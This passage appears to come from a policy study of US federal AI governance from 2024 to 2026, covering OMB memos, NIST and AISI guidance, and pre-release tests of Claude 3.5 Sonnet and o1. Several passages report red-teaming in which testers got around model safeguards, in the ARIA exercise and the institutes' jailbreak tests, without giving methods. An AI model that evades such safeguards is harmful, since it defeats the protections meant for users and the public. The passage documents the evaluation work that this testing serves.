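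OMB's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered the independent regulators that Biden could only "encourage" in his order, because OMB also relied on two Acts of Congress with a wider definition of "agency". The memo did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices. Federal agencies also did not have to impose the practices on recipients of their funding, so a state could run a federally funded benefit program with untested software.

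The memorandum had no computing threshold, unlike the order's reporting duty. OMB wrote that no system was too simple to count as AI unless it only followed rules that people had written. The memorandum therefore covered even small scoring models that federal agencies used.

### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

OMB defined two categories. AI is "rights-impacting" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, and that decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on

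- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, including fair access to housing, credit and jobs; or
- access to critical government resources or services.

AI is "safety-impacting" when its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

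Agencies had to check each use of AI against these definitions. To make that easier, OMB listed purposes for which it presumed a use would qualify if AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome.

| Presumed category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | Deciding who can receive government benefits; face recognition by police; screening job applicants or tenants; risk assessments in asylum cases |
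| Safety-impacting | Running safety-critical parts of dams, power grids or nuclear reactors; moving vehicles and robots; designing or transporting hazardous biological agents |
| Both | Diagnosing patients; flagging them for extra care; allocating care under public insurance |

The biased hospital software described earlier would be in both categories if a veterans' hospital used it. OMB kept "rights" separate from "safety" instead of adopting Harris's broad meaning of "safety", but it put both concerns into one procedure with one deadline. The safety category included some subjects people associate with catastrophic risk, such as biological agents. But the rules applied only to agencies' own use of AI, so they did not cover a member of the public who used a commercial chatbot to design a pathogen.

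### The minimum practices

Nine practices applied to both categories, and OMB added six for rights-impacting AI.

| Practice | Applied to |
|---|---|
| Assess the purpose, benefits, risks and data | Both |
| Test performance in real-world conditions | Both |
| Get a review from someone not directly involved in development | Both |
| Monitor the system continuously | Both |
| Re-evaluate its risks at least once a year | Both |
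| Reduce new risks, or stop using the system | Both |
| Train the people who operate it | Both |
| Decide where a human must oversee or intervene | Both |
| Give public notice and plain-language documentation | Both |
| Test for disparities between groups and reduce discrimination | Rights only |
| Consult affected communities and the public | Rights only |
| Monitor for discrimination after launch | Rights only |
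| Notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them | Rights only |
| Offer human review and a way to appeal | Rights only |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable | Rights only |

### A benefits tool, step by step

If a federal agency bought a model to sort disability claims, and staff usually refused the claims it marked as ineligible, the tool was presumed rights-impacting because it influenced who got benefits. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior official every agency had to appoint, could decide otherwise. To do so, the officer needed a documented risk assessment of that specific system and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

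The agency then writes an impact assessment. It covers the tool's purpose, how the agency will measure the benefit (for example, by shorter waits), who could be hurt if the tool fails, and whether the data suit the task. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use the tool. An official who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment and the test results.

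In a hypothetical test, the agency runs the tool on 2,000 past claims that experts know to be valid, half from people under 50 and half from older people. The tool wrongly marks 40 of the younger group's claims as ineligible and 120 of the older group's. The error rate is 8 percent overall, but 4 percent for the younger group and 12 percent for the older group. Even if the model never saw anyone's age, it could have used length of work history as a proxy. OMB told agencies to look for such proxies. The agency does not need the vendor's source code for any of this, because it can submit claims and observe the results.

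The agency must now reduce disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or make the government treat people less equitably. If it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the tool for decisions. It must also consult the people affected, for example through groups that represent disabled claimants.

Once the tool is in use, the agency tells applicants about it. The agency notifies anyone refused because of the tool and explains how to contact the agency and any right to appeal. Where feasible, a person reconsiders contested cases, and applicants can choose a human decision from the start. The agency keeps checking for discrimination and repeats the real-world test at least once a year.

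The Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement for this tool only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies could also ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Without a waiver or an extension, an agency had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024.

This duty was much stronger than any the order imposed on private landlords or employers. But OMB wrote that the memorandum gave the public no new rights, so if an agency skipped a test, a claimant could not sue under it. Enforcement depended on officials and on outsiders who read the agencies' published inventories of their AI systems.

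### What changed in April 2025

After Trump cancelled Biden's order, his Office of Management and Budget replaced the rules on 3 April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum has a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Seven practices apply to all of these systems.

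| Under M-24-10 | Under M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept, with a cost analysis and a signature from the person accepting the risk; no rule that benefits must outweigh risks |
| Testing before use | Kept |
| Independent review | Kept as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring and yearly re-evaluation | Weakened to monitoring and "periodic" human review "where feasible" |
| Duty to reduce risks or stop | Kept |
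| Operator training and human oversight | Kept |
| Human review and appeal | Kept "when appropriate", and extended to safety uses |
| Consulting affected communities | Weakened to an option for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to people dealing with the system | Removed, though the public inventories continue |
| Notice of decisions against a person | Removed |
| Testing for disparities between groups | Removed |
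| Separate monitoring for discrimination | Weakened to monitoring for effects that may break civil rights law, among other laws |
| Opting out | Removed, except in pilot projects "when possible" |

The single category is closer in form to Harris's idea of one spectrum of risk than M-24-10 was. But most of what OMB removed had protected people from present harms, especially discrimination. In the benefits example, the agency would still have to describe any data about protected groups and plan how to reduce harms such as "unlawful discrimination". But it could launch the tool based on the 8 percent average, without comparing the two age groups. A claimant who was refused could still appeal, but might not know that software had recommended the refusal.

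OMB also changed how it described the risk. In 2024 it listed outputs that are discriminatory or "have a discriminatory effect", but in 2025 it changed this to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The newer wording seems to fit the hospital software less well, because that software can harm one group without using the group's identity.

Agencies can also take a use of AI out of the category more easily than before. The presumption now applies only when AI is a principal basis for a decision, whereas previously it also applied when AI significantly influenced one. An "appropriate" official can set the presumption aside by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, though the agency must still publish a summary of each such determination and the reasons for it. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer approves them.

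### Why much of the procedure survived

OMB did not abolish the whole system, though it could have. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that cancelling Biden's order had not automatically undone what agencies did under it. The system also had older roots than that order, because Trump had signed an order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020 and Congress had passed laws requiring OMB guidance and annual inventories. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new rules, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption but also promised to increase public trust.

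Placing the duty on the agencies that used AI probably helped. A president can direct agencies without a defence statute, and an agency can test a tool without forcing its maker to disclose anything. Companies developing frontier models had little reason to fight these rules, since OMB only encouraged agencies to ask for red-team results when buying generative AI. Agencies also have their own reasons to avoid a tool that wrongly refuses veterans' claims. By contrast, the Commerce Department's reporting rule for frontier developers was still only a proposal when Biden left office.

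This is one case, and the older laws may explain why the rules survived just as well as the choice of whom to regulate does. Neither explains why the discrimination test disappeared while the appeals stayed. The test and the appeals were duties on the same agencies, so a more likely reason is political disagreement about "equity", a word OMB used repeatedly in 2024 and dropped from its definition of AI risk in 2025.

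### How far agencies complied

OMB gave agencies one-year extensions to comply with the 2024 rules for 206 uses of AI, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, after agencies reported trouble with impact assessments, independent evaluations and reducing new risks. The full 2024 inventory contained 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, so more than half seem to have received extra time. OMB replaced the rules before those extensions ran out. The requirement to test for disparities therefore applied for only about four months, and to a minority of the systems it was meant to cover.

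Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the new rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares the inventories:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights- or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Number of uses | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all reported uses | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Of the systems flagged in 2024 that Brookings could match across both years, 85 percent kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, more than half of them on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were systems that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Eight other systems gained the label. Agencies supplied the data themselves, and inconsistent names made many systems impossible to match.

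More than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders cannot check without that information.

The deadline did have some effect. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended anything that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, which exempted them.

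The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update by the time of FedScoop's report. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. This use is close to Harris's example of the wrongly imprisoned father. The public could not see whether the department had met the requirements for the app. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

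The consolidated inventory also lists 110 uses that agencies presumed were high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could serve as a loophole, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision. Her criticism also applies to M-24-10, whose definitions used the same phrase, but that memo's broader presumption and stricter exit rules made the loophole harder to use.

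### Hiring tools in 2026

The phrase became more important on 27 August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies how to apply it. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) did not revise M-25-21, which OPM said still applied, but it advised that tools that screen résumés, summarise candidates or even propose whom to reject are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the tool is high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious".

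In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but warned that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. OPM's condition is sensible on paper, but if software recommends rejecting 900 of 1,000 applicants, an official who properly reviews all 900 files loses much of the time the software was meant to save. Officials in busier offices will be more tempted to approve the list without proper review, and M-25-21 does not require an agency to monitor a tool it has classed as not high-impact.

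A separate legal change may narrow what counts as discrimination in these tools. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that long-standing guidelines on selecting employees were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through "disparate impact" liability. This liability holds an employer responsible for a practice that disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it. OPM then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. M-24-10 had required agencies to look for such unintended gaps between groups.

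## The guidance NIST published in 2024

On 26 July 2024 NIST released two guides to the risks of large AI models, each carrying out a task from Biden's order. The Generative AI Profile lists present harms, including discrimination, alongside weapons. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote the other, a draft on deliberate misuse, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and sexual-abuse images but leaves bias to the Profile. *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists both among that day's releases.

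The front pages show which part of NIST was responsible for each document. The misuse guide, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), has AISI's name on its title page. The Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), has no unit on its title page but lists the AI Innovation Lab in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as its contact. The two units' work was not completely separate, because NIST credits Elham Tabassi, by then AISI's chief technology officer, for work on the Profile.

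### Twelve risks in one list

The Profile applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Both the Profile and the framework are voluntary. NIST consulted a public working group and named twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Weapons information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
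| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or correct guesses of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the energy and computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
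| Human-AI configuration | Relying on a system too much, avoiding it without reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and organised disinformation |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and intimate images of adults who have not consented |
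| Value chain and component integration | Data or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

NIST linked each risk to some of the framework's seven traits of trustworthy AI. It listed "safe" for ten of the twelve risks, including privacy, misinformation and environmental damage. The exceptions are intellectual property and harmful bias. NIST linked harmful bias to fairness and reliability instead. NIST's use of "safe" is nearly as broad as Harris's, but it leaves out discrimination, one of the harms she most wanted the word to cover.

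The list also omits some catastrophic risks, including loss of human control, which Biden had named in his order. NIST included only risks with some existing evidence, so it left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems.

NIST suggested actions organisations could take to address the risks under each of the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Every action has a code, a list of the risks it addresses and a list of the people who might carry it out. The code MS-2.11-002, for example, refers to the second action under "measure" heading 2.11, which is about fairness.

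### How the Profile handles bias

NIST's entry on bias gives the example of image models that showed too few women, members of racial minorities and disabled people when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. A language model may also work less well in some languages or dialects. NIST warns that some groups may end up worse off than they would be without AI if people trust such a model to work equally well for everyone.

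The main actions are under "measure". An organisation should run published tests such as Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and record the tests' limitations. It should compare how well the system works for different groups, and have red teams try prompts that change only a personal detail or give very little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys". It should also talk to the communities the system might affect, and check the training data for gaps and for proxies, such as a dialect that reveals someone's background.

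If the system feeds into a decision with a numerical or yes-or-no result, NIST suggests standard fairness measures, which can give conflicting results. Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose a shortlist from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 400 of 500 (80%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 50 of 500 (10%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
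| All applicants on the shortlist | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

The tool satisfies "demographic parity", which requires both groups to have the same overall chance of selection. It fails "equal opportunity", which requires qualified people in both groups to have the same chance, because a qualified woman is less likely to make the shortlist than a qualified man. It also fails "equalized odds", which requires the two groups to have equal selection rates among qualified people and among unqualified people. NIST names all three measures but leaves the choice to the organisation, and it does not say how large a gap is acceptable.

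Under "manage", NIST suggests ways to reduce the bias these tests find. The employer could retrain the model on more balanced data or reorder its results.

In a footnote, NIST admits that it can be hard to say when a difference between groups is a harm, because that depends on what the AI is compared with. The shortlisting tool might treat women worse than men but better than the previous human recruiter did. NIST therefore chose examples in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would be without it. This partly answers the objection, raised against Harris's speech, that people already do such harm without AI.

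### How it handles weapons

The entry on weapons makes more cautious claims about the size of the risk. NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. But NIST thought that specialised AI tools for designing molecules might help an attacker more than chatbots. It recommended monitoring how well AI can help plan an attack and which data and tools it can access.

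The guidance suggests that a developer write a test plan and a response policy before building a highly capable model, and involve national security experts where the model might threaten security. The developer should set minimum standards for release, and have a plan to stop development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. It should also look for weapons information in the training data, check how the system handles requests for help with weapons, and regularly test whether users can get around the system's safeguards.

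This advice is much less specific than the advice on bias. NIST names benchmarks and formulas for fairness, but it does not name a test for whether a model can help with a pathogen or say what result should stop a release. This is probably partly because researchers had published many fairness tests, while knowledge about weapons is scarce and often secret.

Some of the actions NIST recommends apply to both bias and weapons risks, including independent evaluations, which should be more rigorous where the risk is greater. This fits the argument that the two kinds of harm need similar institutions, even if they need different tests.

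### AISI's guide to misuse

AISI's guide covers weapons in more detail. It is mainly for the companies that first develop large models, and it sets seven objectives. The table applies these objectives to a company planning a model that might help an untrained person grow a dangerous pathogen.

| Objective in the July 2024 draft | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | Describe who might try this, how the model could help and how much harm could follow; predict the model's abilities from similar models |
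| Plan to manage the risk | Decide how much risk is unacceptable and which safeguards it will need |
| Manage the risk of theft | Protect the model's weights, and pause development if the protection is inadequate |
| Measure the risk | Start with cheap tests and move to better ones if the results are worrying; ask independent experts to attack the safeguards |
| Manage the risk before release | Release the model only if the remaining risk is within the company's limit, preferably with a margin of safety |
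| Respond to misuse after release | Look for misuse, and protect outside researchers who report problems in good faith |
| Be transparent | Publish test methods and results, and report incidents |

The company sets its own limit, so a reckless company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. NIST also acknowledges that the measurements are difficult. A fairness tester can run thousands of invented job applications through a tool without hurting anyone, but acting out a real attack in full would be dangerous or unethical, so testers have to use safer substitute tasks. Success on those tasks may not show what an attacker could achieve.

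The guide covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. NIST wrote that it does not address "bias, discrimination, and hallucination", and it refers readers to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the risk framework and the Profile for those topics. It also excludes some catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping human control without anyone intending it.

Sexual-abuse images fall within the guide's scope because people make them deliberately. NIST calls them a "current" harm, in contrast to "emerging" risks such as a new biological weapon. It tells developers to consider such images when listing threats, and suggests removing known abuse images from training data. The guide therefore covers Harris's example of a woman whose partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

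But the guide gives her only limited protection. It applies only to dual-use foundation models as the order defines them, and NIST notes that this leaves out many smaller models that people can also misuse, including some image generators. The Profile reports that custom-built models and mobile apps for making fake intimate images had become a mainstream online business, and the abusive partner might well use one of those.

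### What the second draft added

AISI published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. In its announcement, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it credited comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) cites Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 as a further basis for the work and adds

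- an appendix on how to measure misuse risk;
- separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks;
- advice for other organisations, such as cloud companies, app stores and outside auditors; and
- more emphasis on "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what attackers can already do.

If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of completing a step with a search engine and a 12 percent chance with the model, the marginal risk for that step is two percentage points. The Profile's footnote on bias likewise compares the world with the system to the world without it.

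The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is 16 pages long, almost as long as the main text of the first draft. AISI included no appendix on sexual-abuse images. It kept them in the guide's scope but removed them from its examples of threats developers might list, leaving only weapons and cyberattacks.

AISI also stopped naming bias and discrimination among the risks it did not cover, but the scope did not change. Both drafts excluded discrimination, and AISI still referred readers to the Blueprint. Both also kept "discriminatory outputs" in their definition of red-teaming. The edit may therefore not have been political caution, even though a change of government was close.

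AISI softened some of its advice in the second draft. The first draft advised companies facing too much risk to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a release, and AISI removed the option to cancel. It also replaced the advice to set a risk threshold for each threat with advice to match safeguards to a model's expected abilities. Developers who share their models openly had sought changes, and AISI said it had made the guide more useful to them. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

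### The report on synthetic content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), published in November, came closest to combining the two concerns. Its title page names no unit within NIST, but AISI announced it as its first guidance on synthetic content, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. Three of the people credited in the NIST document, including Tabassi, had also worked on the Profile.

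The report covers harm to individuals, such as fake intimate images and fraud with cloned voices, as well as disinformation that affects a whole society. NIST reviews software that detects fakes, records of where a file came from, and watermarks, which hide information in the content. For sexual-abuse images, it also considers filtering training data, users' requests and the model's output. It refers readers to the Profile and the misuse guide for other measures.

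NIST wrote that no technique is a complete solution. For instance, a watermark can show that a photograph is genuine but cannot stop someone from attaching a false story to it. NIST also wrote that most techniques may be years from widespread use on phones.

### A division of labour or a narrower institute

There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because a biased hiring tool can harm people without anyone meaning it to and so does not fit naturally in a guide to deliberate misuse. The two guides also make up for each other's weaknesses. The Profile names tests for bias, and AISI's guide explains how a developer might assess a threat from weapons. A company that followed both would deal with most of Harris's spectrum of risk, at least for generative AI. The hospital software described earlier would still come under the older framework.

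AISI did not have to limit its guide to misuse. Biden had asked for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of large models and on red-teaming, which he had defined to include the search for discriminatory outputs, so an objective on unequal treatment would have fit his request. AISI excluded discrimination two months after including risks to individual rights in its mission. In November 2023, the White House had also promised guidance for regulators on discrimination, but none of the three documents was that guidance.

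NIST continued to address present harms in 2024, and its AI Safety Institute (AISI) worked on fake and abusive content. But NIST left discrimination out of the guidance published under the institute's name. That matters less if other parts of NIST can test for discrimination and publish the results.

### The red-teaming report NIST did not publish

In October 2024, NIST used the Profile in an exercise in which about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's August 2025 account of the exercise. NIST's ARIA program, which assesses the risks and effects of AI, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The systems included Meta's Llama language model and a tool that makes video avatars, so the testing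 was not limited to frontier models.

The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They examined risks including disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to AI, and some systems also helped with cyberattacks. Participants reportedly found some of the Profile's categories too vague to use, a reasonable worry given that the list ranges from copyright to nuclear weapons.

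NIST never published the report. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. Several people told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

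These explanations come mostly from anonymous sources, and the change of government may be only part of the reason. According to The Decoder, a former NIST employee said that even under Biden it had been "very difficult" to release such studies, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on tobacco and climate change. If that is right, the part of NIST working on present harms already had trouble publishing its results before Trump returned to office.

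### Status in 2026

These documents were never binding, so cancelling Biden's order removed no legal duty to follow them. NIST still offers the Profile and the synthetic content report on its website as final publications, although the Trump administration has called for changes to the framework the Profile is based on.

NIST seems never to have finalized the misuse guide. AISI accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still describes the guide as a draft, but gives its status only as of August 2025. NIST has therefore finished the guidance that covers discrimination, but apparently not the safety institute's guide to weapons and cyberattacks.

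## The national security memorandum and the first model tests

AISI could not require a company to hand over a model, so it needed developers to volunteer. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that gave AISI access to major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

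The agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). If a company had released a model before AISI finished its tests, the institute could probably have done little more than object. NIST said the evaluations would cover "a range of risk areas" but did not name any. At least as NIST described them, the agreements therefore left room for tests related to discrimination as well as weapons.

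About two months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that AISI had completed its first test of a model before release. The department did not name the model, but it was almost certainly an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October. On 24 October, Biden told AISI in detail what to test.

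### What Biden told AISI to test

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing. AISI was to lead all unclassified tests of frontier models before release, except those on nuclear risk, which went to the Energy Department. Biden had promised such a memorandum in his executive order a year earlier.

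| Subject | AISI's task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by a model acting alone, and automated development of other models that can do these things | Test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate | 180 days |
| Human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and free expression | Address them in unclassified tests "as appropriate" | None |
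| Measuring abilities relevant to weapons and cyberattacks | Write guidance for developers | 180 days |
| "Societal risks", such as using models to harass or impersonate people | Write guidance for developers | 180 days |
| General ability in science, mathematics, programming and reasoning | Develop or recommend tests | 180 days |
| All the risks AISI assessed in frontier models | Report to the president on the findings, any fixes and the quality of the methods | 270 days, then yearly |

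The second row contains the clearest instruction AISI ever received to test models for discrimination. In November 2023 the White House had promised only guidance on the subject, and AISI's strategic vision of May 2024 had mentioned individual rights but listed no work on them. But the words "as appropriate" let AISI decide whether a given test should cover discrimination, so it could have met every deadline in the memorandum without testing for bias.

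The guidance on harassment and impersonation did have a deadline, 22 April 2025. It would have been relevant to Harris's example of a woman whose partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. But harassment and impersonation are deliberate, so this task did not cover a model that treats people unequally without anyone intending it. None of the appendices AISI added to its misuse guide in January 2025 was about harassment.

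Biden also gave AISI partners for the security work. He told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, both within 120 days. AISI, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. Any agency that tested an AI system for safety had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. He did not ask any agency to develop similar tests for discrimination.

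Biden mentioned civil liberties and human rights among the subjects that several departments might research. He also suggested studying how to detect and label synthetic content, including fake intimate images, though his example concerned images of "political or public figures". Divyansh Kaushik, who had earlier defended Paul Christiano's appointment, told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security", meaning that it covered everything from the National Science Foundation to the intelligence agencies.

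### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and the UK institute published their results for the upgraded Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both institutes had tested the models before release and told the developers what they found. The Sonnet report covered four subjects: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards against harmful requests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The o1 report covered the first three (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

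They compared the upgraded Sonnet with the previous Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though they did not run every test on every model. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
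| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert (UK institute) | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice (UK institute) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Nine machine-learning problems (AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK institute) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK institute) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In the hacking tests, the model worked in an isolated computer environment with ordinary security tools and had to find a hidden piece of text. Its score was the share of challenges it solved at least once in ten tries. The UK institute had 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. It defined an "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional experience. On the machine-learning problems, a score of zero meant no improvement on a simple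 starting solution, and 100 percent meant matching the best human result.

Many of the score differences are small. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of AISI's 40 hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. The o1 model solved 18, a lead of ten percentage points. This is only slightly larger than the standard error of eight points that AISI gave for o1's score, which measures how much the score might have changed with a different set of challenges. The o1 model also solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three more in cryptography, which is better evidence of progress.

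AISI tested both models on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting laboratory procedures. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than human experts on three of the five sets of questions, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use analysis software. o1 seemed to do worse than the experts on four sets and about as well on tables. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

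Even on catastrophic risk, the published evidence was indirect. These questions were not about weapons, and AISI acknowledged that it had measured help with ordinary research rather than with "unequivocally risky activities". It also acknowledged that studies of people doing real laboratory work would be more informative.

In the safeguard tests, both institutes sent the upgraded Sonnet harmful requests and used known techniques to try to get around its refusals. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that these techniques worked in most cases, as earlier research had found with other companies' models. The institutes published no safeguard results for o1. The version they tested did not yet have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public version, which may be why, though they did not say so.

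The institutes acknowledged that they had little time, used fairly simple software to let the models act, and spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks. o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which probably lowered some of its scores. The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release. Later models have far surpassed these scores, so the tests now matter mainly as a record of what the institutes chose to measure.

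### Whether they tested for present harms

Neither report contains a test for discrimination or privacy, and fraud appears only indirectly. In the safeguard tests for Sonnet, the UK institute used 46 requests from its own collection on criminal activity, eight of which concerned fraud and identity theft. These requests measured whether the model would refuse to help, not how useful its help would be to a criminal. One of the UK institute's software tasks was to build a fake online service that steals access keys, but the institute scored it as a test of programming. The institute also had a category for tricking people into giving access to their systems, but did not test it.

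The two published tests covered only one end of the "spectrum of risks" in AISI's strategic vision, and neither report indicated that individual rights were part of AISI's mission. However, AISI had never said that each test would cover every risk, and it had been testing models for only a few months. It may also have run tests it did not publish.

OpenAI was measuring bias in o1 during the same period. It described two methods in the system card, a report on its own safety tests that it published with the model (OpenAI, 2024). One was BBQ, a public set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. A question might mention a young person and an old person and ask which of them is bad with computers. If the text does not say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. o1 got 96 percent of these ambiguous questions right, compared with 63 percent for o1-preview.

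The second method tested the models on invented decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. OpenAI varied the patient's age, race and gender while keeping the rest of the question the same. It then used a statistical model to estimate how much each trait changed the answer, after allowing for differences between the questions. o1 did better than GPT-4o when the question only implied a person's traits, but worse when it stated them.

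An independent tester might have wanted to check that last result, since a newer model had done worse than an older one on a measure of discrimination. The effect on patients is hard to predict, however, because OpenAI's rules forbid using the model for these decisions, and a hospital that ignored the rules would write its own instructions and add medical records, which could make the bias larger or smaller.

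### The testing task force

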